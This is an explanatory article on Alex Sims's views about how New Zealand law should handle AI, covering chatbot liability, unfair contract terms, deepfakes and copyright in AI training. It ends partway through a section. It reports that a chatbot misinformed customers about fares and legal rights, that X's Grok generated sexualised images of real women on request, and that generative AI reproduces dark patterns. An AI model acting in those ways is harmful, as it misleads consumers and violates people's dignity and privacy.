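# Alex Sims on how New Zealand law should regulate AI

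## Who is Alex Sims, and what AI law does New Zealand have?

Alex Sims is a professor of commercial law at the University of Auckland Business School who writes and broadcasts on copyright, consumer law, blockchain and artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has addressed several questions about AI and New Zealand law, including who is responsible when a company's chatbot misinforms a customer and whether AI companies should pay for the works they train on. New Zealand has no general AI statute. The government relies on existing laws and voluntary guidance, which ministers call the light-touch approach, so a legal dispute about AI there will usually be decided under a statute that Parliament passed for another purpose. Several of those statutes deal with copyright and consumer law, which Sims has worked on since early in her career.

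### From copyright to blockchain

Sims did not plan to be an academic. She was looking for a job as a lawyer when the head of the Department of Commercial Law offered her a one-year contract, she recalled in *Law and other paradoxes*, the edited text of her April 2024 inaugural lecture. She started in January 2000 and never left. Her first field was intellectual property, "focusing mainly on limiting copyright law", and in the lecture she still maintained that too much protection stifles creativity. Her example was blockchain, a shared digital record that no central authority manages. She thinks it developed so quickly because intellectual property rights did not get in the way. In her recent articles, though, she wants AI companies to pay authors.

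Her second area was consumer law, which she took up after someone advised her that she needed another area. Her third was blockchain, which she came to more or less by accident. In May 2016, while preparing a grant application on mobile payments, she listened to two podcasts about blockchain and talked her colleague into studying cryptocurrencies instead. By her own account, she knew nothing about banking, finance or blockchain at the time. Two years later she was principal researcher on a report that warned the government against trying to ban cryptocurrencies and urged it to help New Zealand become a hub for financial technology (University of Auckland, *NZ needs to jump on blockchain train*, 2018). She later served as one of two independent advisers to a parliamentary committee inquiry into cryptocurrencies. She also wrote what she calls a "very belated" PhD on decentralised autonomous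 organisations (DAOs), whose rules are written into programs on a blockchain and whose token holders typically vote on decisions.

Sims was gloomier about technology in the lecture than her career would suggest. She said that "human flourishing" underlies all her research and that technology is making many things worse, giving social media and young people's mental health as her first example. She had been attracted to blockchain because it can enforce rules automatically, but this now worries her. She asked her audience to imagine trying to buy a plane ticket and having the payment blocked because they had used up their carbon allowance for the year.

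Much of her public commentary is on radio. She appears as a technology commentator on Nine to Noon, a weekday programme of the public broadcaster RNZ. In RNZ's *Cryptocurrencies inquiry report, AI biases* (2023), she covered the committee's findings and asked whether AI bias just reflects human bias. In RNZ's *How technology can help improve access to justice* (2025), she looked at tools that help people challenge parking tickets or file court documents. RNZ publishes the audio with a short summary that tends to give the topic but not her conclusion, so her written articles are much better evidence of what she thinks.

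### Her first writing on ChatGPT

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing works to produce text, images, sound or code in response to instructions, called prompts. Sims (2026), in *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works*, gives the example of prompting the music generator Suno for an upbeat 80s pop song about cycling through central Auckland.

Universities were among the first institutions to panic when the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Sims was early to write about them. In *ChatGPT and the future of university assessments*, Sims (2023) argued against both returning to pen-and-paper exams and banning the chatbot. Exams would keep it out only if every assessment took place in person, and they are poor at showing whether someone can work in a team or present an argument aloud. A ban would depend on detection software that makes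 mistakes and that students can get around, and she feared they would put more effort into evading it than into the course. She wanted to keep some in-person assessment in most courses and rethink the rest. For example, a lecturer might give students a question and an answer and have them explain what is wrong with each, or might mark the quality of the prompts that students write. She based this on the view that graduates would be competing with people who use AI well, and that those who could not use it might become unemployable in many professions.

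Sims was blunter five weeks later in *The importance of being emotional*. She wrote that a new technology usually replaces an older one, and does so slowly, as digital cameras replaced film. She thought generative AI was different because it was improving very fast and replacing human knowledge and skill. As evidence, she gave an example from advertising, where one person could now do in under three hours what had taken several people three days. That person still had to be highly skilled in both marketing and using the tools. She wrote that people who could not adapt would lose out painfully, and that "no one should be surprised".

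The two pieces partly conflict. In February Sims had written that AI tools "are not a replacement for human expertise" and had pointed out that accountants were still needed after spreadsheets arrived. The advertising example partly reconciles the two, since the expert who stays becomes more productive and her colleagues are no longer needed, but the February article does not mention the colleagues. The March view has held up better as the models have improved. Sims did not call for a change in the law in either piece. She mentioned the technology leaders who were then calling for a pause in AI development, but neither backed nor opposed them. She advised both workers and universities to learn the tools. In October 2025, she appeared in RNZ's *Is increasing use of AI damaging students' learning ability?* (2025) to discuss an MIT study of students' brains and an Oxford report on young people's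 own experience.

### The light-touch approach

In July 2024 Judith Collins, then the technology minister, set out the government's AI policy in a Cabinet paper. Magzter's *Applying Intelligence to AI* quotes the paper's call for a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach", under which ministers should consider new rules only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks". According to the law firm Duncan Cotterill's *New Zealand's Regulatory Approach to AI and Steps NZ Businesses Should Take*, the government reasoned that because AI is a general-purpose technology, a statute aimed at "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" would probably cover too much and hurt productivity. Ministers would amend existing laws where necessary, and businesses could otherwise expect voluntary guidelines, industry codes and technical standards.

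The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published a national strategy a year later. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), subtitled "Investing with confidence", is mostly about getting private firms to use AI. MBIE issued *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* in the same month. RNZ (2025) reported that Shane Reti, by then the minister, described the government's job as reducing barriers to adoption and giving clear guidance, with a potential gain to the economy of an estimated $76 billion by 2038. In *July Milestones & August Action* (2025), the AI Forum of New Zealand welcomed the strategy; the industry body had wanted one since it formed in 2017.

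There is a decent case for this approach. New Zealand mostly buys its AI from abroad, and a New Zealand statute would have little influence over how a company in California builds a model. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, wants more regulation but agrees on this point. He told the Science Media Centre, for *AI experts call for more regulation*, that the country does not need its own act to govern development inside multinationals. A small country can also wait and copy whatever works elsewhere. Joshua Yuvaraj, an Auckland law lecturer, added in the same collection that companies may leave restrictive jurisdictions much as they leave high-tax ones. In 2024, according to Duncan Cotterill, the Privacy Commissioner saw no need yet for a law specific to AI.

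The Commissioner also wanted quick progress on explaining how existing laws apply to AI, and the policy looks weakest on this point. It promises businesses certainty, but telling them that existing laws still apply is not much help if it is unclear what those laws require. Duncan Cotterill, a firm that advises businesses, called the application of current law to AI "unclear and untested". Andhov (2025) wrote in *New Zealand's Strategy on AI* that the strategy brought "more uncertainty than clarity".

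### The open letter and the calls for an AI office

More than twenty AI experts made the broader case against the policy in an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins, calling for binding regulation and a national oversight body. They published it on 1 September 2025, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote the letter with Chris McGavin, his co-director at a consultancy, and law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway. McGavin told the Science Media Centre that rules should be stricter for riskier AI, with very few for a spell checker and many for a facial recognition tool. Lensen has cited the European Union's AI Act as a model of this approach. The Act requires risk assessments and human oversight for AI in areas such as employment and places very few requirements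 on most other uses.

"Risk-based" has a different meaning in the letter than it does for the Cabinet. The Cabinet uses risk to decide whether to legislate at all, while in the letter risk determines how heavy a company's legal duties should be once a law imposes them.

Mudgway gave the most concrete argument. She pointed out that the criminal offence of making an intimate visual recording requires the victim to have been in a place where she could reasonably expect privacy. A deepfake, an image or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person, need not involve any such place. Her argument is persuasive because the gap is real and specific to one statute. But Parliament could close it by amending that statute, which is how the light-touch approach is meant to work. Her argument best supports the complaint that the government has been slow. A member's bill on deepfakes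 from Laura McClure of ACT, a party in the governing coalition, passed its first reading only in May 2026, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026).

The argument about adoption is harder to settle. Ministers fear that rules would slow the uptake of AI. McGavin and another signatory, Olivia Erdelyi, argue that the lack of rules is already slowing it, because people distrust what nobody regulates and firms hesitate when they cannot tell what is lawful. The evidence since then suits neither side very well. Lensen told Tribe, for *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), that New Zealanders seem to be among the world's heaviest users of AI products such as Claude and also among the most distrustful of them. If so, distrust has not kept people away, and they have not needed much coaxing either. (Use of a chatbot by individuals is a poor measure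 of what firms do with AI, so the point should not be pushed far.)

By September 2026, the demand had narrowed to a government-led body. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, reported calls for one that could coordinate work at home and represent the country in international talks on AI safety. Knott had made the same argument a year earlier, saying that other countries send their AI safety institutes to these talks and New Zealand doesn't have one.

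The idea immediately became an issue in the general election campaign. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the Labour Party promised an Office of AI with a senior minister accountable for it, and accused National, the largest governing party, of leaving too many decisions to big technology companies. The Greens wanted an office that would grow into an independent commission. National rejected the idea. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, called the strategy "proportionate to the risks that are there" and said the party wanted the country to be "fast followers of good practice", in remarks to RNZ quoted by News Wire. ACT's leader, David Seymour, supported only having somebody in government monitor developments overseas.

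Neither bloc won a majority in New Zealand's election, in which voting closed on 7 November 2026. The governing coalition won 65 seats, one short, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. It needs the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, as Reuters reported in *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government unlikely before the new year. So in early December Luxon leads a caretaker government, the light-touch approach remains in force, and an AI office is still a campaign promise of parties that cannot currently form a government on their own.

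### Where Sims stands on the national approach

Sims does not seem to have published a view on any of this as a whole. Her author profile on The Conversation, a site for articles by academics, lists AI regulation among her current research interests, but each of her articles deals with one law or one problem. She does not say in any of them whether New Zealand should have an AI statute or an AI office. The Science Media Centre quoted some of the open letter's authors and signatories. Sims was not among them, but she may still have signed it. Alexandra Andhov, who criticised the strategy, directs the Auckland research centre to which Sims belongs, but Sims may not share her opinion.

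Sims's warning that New Zealand "faces the risk of being left behind" was about blockchain, not AI. It appeared in the text and a photo caption of RNZ's *Is NZ dragging the blockchain?* (2019), where she also warned that without a good base at home the work would go overseas. RNZ reused the caption in *Who is to blame when a chatbot gives a wrong answer?* (2024), where it reads like support for the government's position on AI. MBIE's *Why New Zealand needs an AI strategy* uses nearly the same words, offering the choice to "embrace AI or risk being left behind".

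Her position on AI has to be inferred from her proposals about particular laws, which do not all favour the same approach. The 2018 report recommended that the government encourage a new technology. In her 2026 article on copyright, she argues that creators should receive some payment from AI companies, and urges readers who agree to email the minister while the government reviews the question. Her research on unfair contract terms convinced her that most businesses will ignore a consumer law that the responsible agency barely enforces. That last finding matters most for the light-touch approach, because a government that declines to write new rules for AI is relying on existing ones to work.

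## Who should answer when AI misleads or harms people?

In an RNZ interview on 22 February 2024, Sims discussed who is to blame when a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer. A tribunal in British Columbia had ruled on such a case eight days earlier. RNZ presented the case as an indication of who might be held liable, but its summary does not include Sims's view of it. The case is also a fair test of the light-touch approach, because the tribunal decided it under ordinary law rather than AI-specific law.

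### Moffatt v Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. According to its chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, but that page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied within a week. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

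In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is his, and the airline does not seem to have put it so boldly. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the whole website. He saw no reason why a customer should check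 one part of it against another.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Rivers made two ten-dollar slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. On his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The reasoning about the website is hard to fault, but Air Canada made the case easy to decide by giving no evidence about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it never produced. The decision is not binding in New Zealand. In *Navigating the rise of AI* (2025), the Commerce Commission cites it while advising businesses to monitor what their AI produces, and notes that the decision did not come from a court.

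### The same facts in New Zealand

A New Zealand passenger would probably have an easier case. Section 9 of the Fair Trading Act forbids misleading conduct in trade, and section 13 forbids certain false statements, including those about prices and consumers' rights. A company can breach either section without being careless, so the passenger would not need to prove that the airline failed to take reasonable care with its chatbot. The courts ask whether the conduct would probably have misled a reasonable person in the customer's position and whether it caused the loss. The airline would point to the link in the chatbot's answer. A customer who ignores an obvious correction may struggle to blame the error for the loss, but a link inside an answer that looks complete is hardly an obvious correction. The passenger could take the claim to the Disputes Tribunal, which hears small claims without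 lawyers.

The Consumer Guarantees Act would add little, because it deals with the quality of goods and services and nothing was wrong with the flights. It matters more when the AI is what the consumer has bought. Pratley (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a guide for the watchdog Consumer NZ, gives the example of a fridge that still keeps food cold after its AI has stopped writing shopping lists. The buyer is entitled to a repair, a replacement or a refund. A chatbot subscription is harder. The Act has classed software as goods since 2003, and goods must be durable and fit for purpose, but it is unclear what durability means for a model that keeps changing, or how many false answers make one unfit. (Sims has served in Consumer NZ's governance, but the guide is not hers and does not quote her.)

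Pratley is less sure than the Canadian tribunal about who answers for a chatbot. In her example, a shopper's new shorts arrive ripped, and the seller's chatbot wrongly tells the shopper they have no right to a remedy. Misleading consumers about their rights is illegal, but the law requires a *person* to have done it. Pratley suggests that the seller might argue that the chatbot was beyond its reasonable control, and she worries that nobody would then be responsible.

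This argument is weaker under the Fair Trading Act than Sims fears. If a chatbot's answers are the seller's own conduct, like the words on its returns page, the seller is directly answerable for them. Rivers took roughly this view. Otherwise, section 45 makes a company answerable for what its employees and agents do on its behalf. A chatbot is neither in the ordinary sense, but the Commerce Commission thinks a pricing algorithm is arguably the agent of the firm that uses it under a similar attribution rule in competition law, and the same reasoning could apply to chatbots.

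Section 44 provides a defence for causes beyond the defendant's control, but it applies to prosecutions, so it would not help against a shopper who claims compensation. A seller facing prosecution would also have to prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, which would be difficult if it had put a chatbot in front of customers and never checked the answers. A seller that had tested and monitored its chatbot might well succeed. That seems fair for a criminal charge, and it would not affect the shopper's own claim. Pratley raises the possibility of changing the definition of personhood, which seems a far bigger change than the problem needs. Still, no New Zealand court seems to have ruled on the point.

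### Unfair contract terms and enforcement

If a shopper believes what a misleading chatbot says, they will never make a claim. Sims's research on unfair contract terms covers a version of this problem, in which consumers have a legal right but get very little use out of it.

Since March 2015 the Fair Trading Act has let a court declare a term in a standard consumer contract unfair if the term creates a significant imbalance between the parties, protects no legitimate business interest and would harm the consumer. Sims gives the example of a term that lets a gym move up to 12 kilometres away while its members have to keep paying. But only the Commerce Commission can ask for a declaration. Until it gets one, courts and tribunals must enforce the term against the consumer, unless the term breaches some other part of consumer law.

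Sims suspected that businesses would ignore such a law. She had a student analyse online contracts about three months before it took effect, and nine months afterwards she collected the same businesses' latest contracts. *Mind your Ts and Cs*, a press release on the results published by Scoop, puts the number of contracts at 114. They contained 1,225 unfair terms before the law and 1,086 after. Businesses had changed only a third of the contracts to try to comply, and large companies did better than small ones (39 percent against 27 percent). In 56 percent of the contracts, the business could change the price or the service whenever it liked and still charge customers for leaving.

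*New Zealand's Unfair Contract Terms Law Fails to Incentivise Businesses to Remove* (Stace, Chan and Sims, 2020) describes a second study, which Victoria University of Wellington carried out with MBIE in 2018 and 2019. The study compared the 2015 and 2018 contracts of 119 businesses. *NZ firms still include potentially unfair contract terms* (Stace and Sims, 2020) reports that the number of potentially unfair terms rose by 9.2 percent and that only 22 of the 119 contracts had fewer than before.

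These figures mostly agree with those in Sims's 2024 lecture. She gave the first fall as 10 percent, but it is just over 11 percent when calculated from the totals. She recalled that every contract in the first study had unfair terms, while the press release lists four exceptions that were more like delivery terms. She also called the terms unfair, while the 2020 articles call them "potentially unfair", which is more accurate because only a court can decide. The later rise is harder to interpret because "2015" could mean either of her two collections. If it means the one after the law, a 9.2 percent increase would bring the total to about 1,190, slightly below the original total. If it means the one before, contracts had become worse than they were without the law. The two sets of contracts differ a little, so these comparisons are rough, but on either reading the law had achieved very little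 in three years.

Sims explains the result by imagining a business that hears about the new law, then realises that its customers cannot use it and that the Commission is barely enforcing it. An ethical business would comply anyway, but in her view most businesses do not act ethically. In the press release, though, she said the Commission was doing a really good job but lacked the resources to police the law. She wanted New Zealand to copy Australia and let consumers challenge unfair terms themselves, in the courts and the Disputes Tribunal. Stace and Sims also called for more active enforcement. By December 2020 the Commission had brought only two court cases over unfair terms.

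The industries with significant increases were telecommunications and health and fitness, which does not fit her explanation very well, because the Commission had reviewed both telecommunications and gym contracts. Perhaps the effect of a review wears off, or perhaps a review does not deter businesses unless a court case backs it up. The counts also don't distinguish businesses that had weighed up the risk from those that had never read the law. Large companies, which have lawyers, had a better record, which suggests that ignorance of the law played some part.

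Her lesson applies only partly to chatbots. Someone misled by a chatbot can go to the Disputes Tribunal without waiting for the Commission, as Sims wants people to be able to do over unfair terms. But claims take a lot of effort for small sums. Moffatt's case, over a claim for C$880, ended 15 months after the flights, and few people would go through that over a purchase as small as a pair of shorts. If a company's chatbot wrongly turns away a thousand customers, only a handful may complain, and it would take a regulator to pursue the other cases.

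The same difficulty arises with dark patterns, interface designs that trick people into buying or sharing things they did not mean to. Sims discussed their legal status on RNZ's *Tech* in August 2025 and their effect on privacy on the same programme in September. The Commission warns that generative AI often reproduces dark patterns, because they are common in the web pages it was trained on.

### Sims on deepfakes

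On deepfakes, Sims also starts from enforcement but reaches a different conclusion. Clement (2024), in *Legislative gap leaves New Zealand exposed to deepfakes*, quotes her as saying that "enforcing those laws is the problem" and that even a successful prosecution comes after the harm. She prefers a mix of other tools. Victims should use the platforms' takedown procedures, and everybody should learn not to trust photos, videos or voice recordings, even from reputable sources. Technology, possibly including a blockchain, could confirm who issued an image and that nobody has altered it since, but she acknowledges that people would have to check, which "goes against human nature".

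Scepticism helps much more against fraud than against sexual deepfakes, whose victims are mostly women. Clement describes an employee in Hong Kong who sent scammers NZ$42 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Phoning the real officer to check might have prevented the loss. Some of the harm from sexual deepfakes comes from people believing them, but classmates can also harm a victim by sharing an image they know is fake.

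Of Sims's views, her confidence in takedowns has held up least well. "Social media has zero tolerance for posting non-consensual nudity, that actually works," she told Clement. According to the same article, one deepfake of the singer Taylor Swift was viewed 47 million times in the 17 hours before it was removed. In January 2026, users of X were getting the site's own chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and the results spread in public replies. X already had a rule against non-consensual nudity, but it was of little use when the company itself supplied the tool. Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, so it was debatable whether the rule covered them. X restricted the feature only after regulators in several countries intervened. Sims's claim may still hold for platforms that want to remove such material, but takedowns cannot be the main protection if some platforms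 are unwilling to act.

Netsafe (2026), the non-profit that receives complaints about online harm, adds that removing one copy of a synthetic image may achieve very little, because anyone can edit, regenerate and repost the image across several services.

### The gap in the Harmful Digital Communications Act

The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 treats real and fake images differently. Since 2022 it has been an offence under section 22A to post a real intimate recording of someone without consent, whether or not the poster meant any harm. But the definition of an intimate recording seems to require the victim's actual body. Arran Hunt, a lawyer who spoke to Clement, thought it would take a very adventurous bench to fit a deepfake into it. The prosecution is then left with the Act's general offence and has to prove an intention to cause harm. Someone who posted the image for money,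 notoriety or sexual gratification may escape, in which case the victim usually gets an apology and a removal at best. Netsafe had asked Parliament to cover synthetic images when it was amending the Act in 2021. (Sexual deepfakes of children are already illegal under the censorship law.)

Laura McClure's member's bill, the *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, would close the gap by extending the definition of "intimate visual recording", in both this Act and the Crimes Act, to images that someone has created, synthesised or altered. A person who makes or shares a sexual deepfake without consent could then face up to three years in prison.

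McClure has a good answer to Sims on enforcement. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026), she told the select committee that police tend not to pursue these cases because they have to prove intent. If so, enforcement is weak partly because of how Parliament wrote the offence, and a better-written offence would improve it. RNZ's *How would a move to criminalise pornographic deepfakes in New Zealand work?* (2025) describes what seems to have been the country's first prosecution for a pornographic deepfake. The victim and her father had found the culprit and obtained a confession themselves. In *First explicit deepfake sentencing*, McClure objected to families having to carry this sort of burden.

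Australia outlawed the sharing of sexual deepfakes in 2024, and several popular "nudify" apps have since become unavailable there, according to the country's online safety regulator, cited in MacManus (2026), *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations*. The new offence may not be the only cause, because Australia also has that regulator. New Zealand has no equivalent, and a minister scrapped a plan for one. Still, Australia's experience is some evidence that the law can act on the few companies that supply the tools, without catching every person who uses them. A New Zealand parliamentary committee wants the government to ban such apps immediately, according to Vine's *Final report on harm young New Zealanders encounter online released*.

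Sims's position on deepfakes also seems inconsistent with her position on contracts. When nobody enforced the law on unfair terms, she wanted to let consumers enforce it themselves, but she took poor enforcement against deepfakes as a reason to look outside the law. She has some reason to treat the two differently. A gym has an address and can refund a fee, while an anonymous poster may be overseas, and a court ruling can't undo the victim's humiliation. But many offenders are not anonymous, such as the student in one of Netsafe's cases who had made intimate images of classmates.

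### Foreign laws, satire and the fate of the bill

By July 2025 Sims was paying more attention to legislation. On RNZ's *Tech* (2025) that month, she compared how South Korea, the United States and Denmark were using the law against deepfakes, and warned that some proposals could stifle satire and free expression. South Korea had made it a crime to make, possess or watch sexual deepfakes. The American Take It Down Act criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Act gives legal force to the remedy Sims had favoured in 2024.

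Denmark's government proposed something more unusual, a copyright for each person over their own face, body and voice. Sims discussed it in 95bFM's *Denmark's attempt to tackle the deepfake epidemic* (2025). The station's summary includes critics' objections that the law would be ineffective or that it treats a face like a work of art, but not her own view. Her argument about enforcement would count against the proposal, because copyright owners generally have to enforce their rights themselves, and a teenager is badly placed to sue anyone over a fake nude in circulation. On the other hand, platforms already have systems for removing material on copyright grounds.

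A right over every realistic imitation also threatens satire more than McClure's bill does, since the bill covers only intimate images. But the New Zealand Law Society's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), a submission to the select committee, raises much the same worry as Sims. The definition of an intimate image includes a person wearing only underwear, so a video that showed a politician in long woollen underwear to mock a cut to pensioners' winter heating payments could be a crime. The society supports the bill's aim but recommends a defence for satire and political comment, which the defendant would have to prove. It also wants a clearer test of when somebody "appears to be" the person in an image.

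Netsafe strongly supports the bill and asks for one change. The new definition covers images made "without the knowledge or consent" of the person in them, and Netsafe fears a defendant could argue that the victim knew about or had agreed to the original photograph.

The bill was drawn from the ballot in October 2025, as RNZ's *Bill to criminalise explicit 'deepfakes' pulled from ballot* (2025) reported, and passed its first reading the following May. The select committee had until 19 November 2026 to report, according to the New Zealand Parliament website, but Parliament dissolved on 1 October. More than 60 unfinished bills lapse at the end of the term, 25 of them in committee, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026), and MacManus had already written that this one could not become law before the next term. The new Parliament can vote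 to reinstate lapsed bills, and this one has a decent chance because its first reading was unanimous, but the timing is uncertain while a caretaker government is in office. Until Parliament passes this bill or something like it, prosecutors in cases about sexual deepfakes of adults will usually still have to prove that the person who posted the deepfake meant to cause harm.

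## What should copyright law do about generative AI?

Sims has given the government more direct advice on copyright than on chatbots or deepfakes. In August 2026 she argued that AI companies should pay for the works they train on, and that New Zealand should follow Australia and the United Kingdom rather than the United States. A year earlier she argued that New Zealand copyright law may already protect some images people make with AI, and that owners who fail to mark those images properly should lose the right to sue.

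### Bartz v Anthropic

Sims's warning about the United States is based on a suit by three authors against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of print books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had also emailed major publishers about licences but "let those conversations wither".

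American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Alsup applied them separately to training and to keeping a library. He found that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and the authors did not allege that Claude had output copies of their books to users. Scanning the purchased books was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if some of the books were later used for training. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for US$1.5 billion.

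Sims points out that each author received only $5,000. Her figures of 400,000 authors and 15,000 publishers give an average of about US$3,600 before legal fees, so she may mean New Zealand dollars. The money was for piracy, and under Alsup's ruling a company that buys one used copy of a book and trains on it owes the author nothing.

Her main criticism is that the ruling "didn't account for the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". That isn't quite right, because Alsup did consider the market. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he found that training would not displace demand for the books, and he declined to count lost licence fees as harm. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, quotes his reason, which was that a licensing market could develop but "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

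Sims is not alone in disagreeing with Alsup's answer. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance complains that he spent one page on the factor that many lawyers think matters most. The Authors Guild objects that a licensing market already exists, and Alsup himself mentioned a deal between another technology company and a major publisher. But the argument from lost fees is somewhat circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law requires a licence, which is what the court had to decide.

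Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same US District Court for the Northern District of California, accused Alsup of "brushing aside" market harm. He worried about AI flooding the market with competing works, but agreed with Alsup on lost licence fees. Market flooding seems to be a better argument for authors than lost licence fees, but Sims's article does not include it.

### Fair dealing, and training that happens abroad

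New Zealand has fair dealing instead of fair use, and Sims thinks it "extremely unlikely" that Anthropic's copying would qualify. She doesn't give her reasons, but the Copyright Act supports her view. The closest listed purpose is research or private study, and section 43 does not permit more than one copy of the same work on any one occasion. Anthropic admitted that it had made more copies than it could estimate of the books it selected for training. In *Do you own your AI-generated content?*, a guide from the law firm Bell Gully, Massey, Hernon and colleagues (2026) also warn that training on copyright works without a licence or an exception may infringe.

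The Act gives copyright owners control only over copying in New Zealand, but the big AI companies train their models elsewhere. Sims's article does not deal with this difficulty, and a British case shows how much it matters.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London. According to Clayton Utz's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty's first claim was that Stability had scraped about 12 million images to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining argument was that the model itself was an infringing article, which Stability had imported. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an "article" could be intangible. But according to a summary on Mondaq, the claim failed because the court found that the model did not store or reproduce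 the photographs.

MinterEllison's *AI copyright litigation in Australia* says that the wording of Australian law could lead to a different result there. New Zealand's rules on importing infringing copies are closer to Britain's, and a New Zealand court would probably take the British judgment seriously, though it would not have to follow it. The outcomes are awkward for Sims because the large payment came in the country she does not want to copy. In Britain, one of the two countries she does want to copy, Getty's copyright claim failed even though the law had no exception for commercial AI training.

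Whether a model contains copies of its training data is also less settled than the Getty judgment suggests. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models did. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that a model stores statistical relationships rather than files, and that its output usually involves some chance. Even so, researchers have extracted nearly word-for-word text of some copyright works from some models. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and his co-author expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a particular work only if getting that work out is straightforward. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies, including Anthropic in this case, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

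If New Zealand courts took the same approach, an author whose novel could easily be extracted from a model might be able to sue whoever supplied the model in New Zealand, wherever it was trained. Most authors could not, though, and a company that keeps its model overseas and sends only the answers to New Zealand may not be importing anything.

The stakes are higher in the United States, where more than a hundred lawsuits are pending. *Copyright Law and Generative AI*, the University of Auckland's announcement of Lemley's lecture, says the lawsuits will determine "whether AI models are legal at all".

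### Should New Zealand allow text and data mining?

Sims opposes a text and data mining exception, which AI companies have requested from several governments. It would let them copy works for computer analysis, including training, without permission. Australia and the United Kingdom both considered an exception but backed away after creators objected. The British government had proposed to allow training unless the copyright owner opted out. It backed away from that proposal in March 2026 and, according to Massey and colleagues, had no immediate plans to legislate.

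Declining to create an exception, though, only preserves a right that owners must then enforce or license to get paid. Sims also overstates the support she has from MBIE, which handles copyright policy. She describes the ministry as agreeing that nobody should use creators' work without fair compensation, but in the passage she quotes, which comes from voluntary guidance, the ministry says only that compensating creators "can support" the creation of new works.

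The usual argument for an exception is that it would make New Zealand more competitive. Austin, in *AI companies want copyright exemptions*, notes that Japan and Singapore changed their laws in the hope of attracting AI business, and that European law permits some text and data mining. An exception probably won't attract a leading AI company to New Zealand. A more persuasive argument is that it would help developers who are already there. Because the Act governs copying in New Zealand, a strict rule restricts a Wellington start-up or an Auckland university but not their foreign competitors. An exception for non-commercial research would help the university but not the start-up.

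It is also unclear how much of the money would reach artists. Noble and McSherry (2026) wrote *EFF to Courts* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. They argue that using copyright to lock in existing gatekeepers and large rights holders' profits helps neither the public nor individual artists. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (2026), they warn against seeing the American lawsuits simply as authors and publishers fighting Big Tech.

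Graeme Austin, a law professor at Melbourne and Victoria University of Wellington, prefers licensing. He compares it to the fee a bar pays to play background music. Creative industries are already developing licences for AI training, including in New Zealand, but they still need ways to monitor use and divide the income. Austin argues that nobody will invest in this if AI companies can use the works for free. He adds that licences, unlike uncontrolled scraping, can help ensure that Māori content is used appropriately.

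He is right about the incentive, but a market also needs buyers, and a developer that trains abroad does not need a New Zealand licence. To reach such a developer, Parliament would have to attach conditions to offering the model in New Zealand, such as disclosing the training data or paying a levy. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that the party wants a framework that lets creators control the use of their work and get paid for it, and that its leader, Chris Hipkins, wants to align New Zealand's approach with Australia's. Alignment looks sensible, because a country of five million people has little leverage to impose such conditions on its own.

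### The report due by March 2027

Cameron Brewer, the minister of commerce and consumer affairs, had planned to leave generative AI for later. In his office's *Policy decisions on copyright including free trade agreement obligations* (2026), he told his colleagues that the subject was complex and that there was no consensus on it. He identified two main questions: whether developers may train on copyright works, and whether the law should protect what AI produces and, if so, who should own it.

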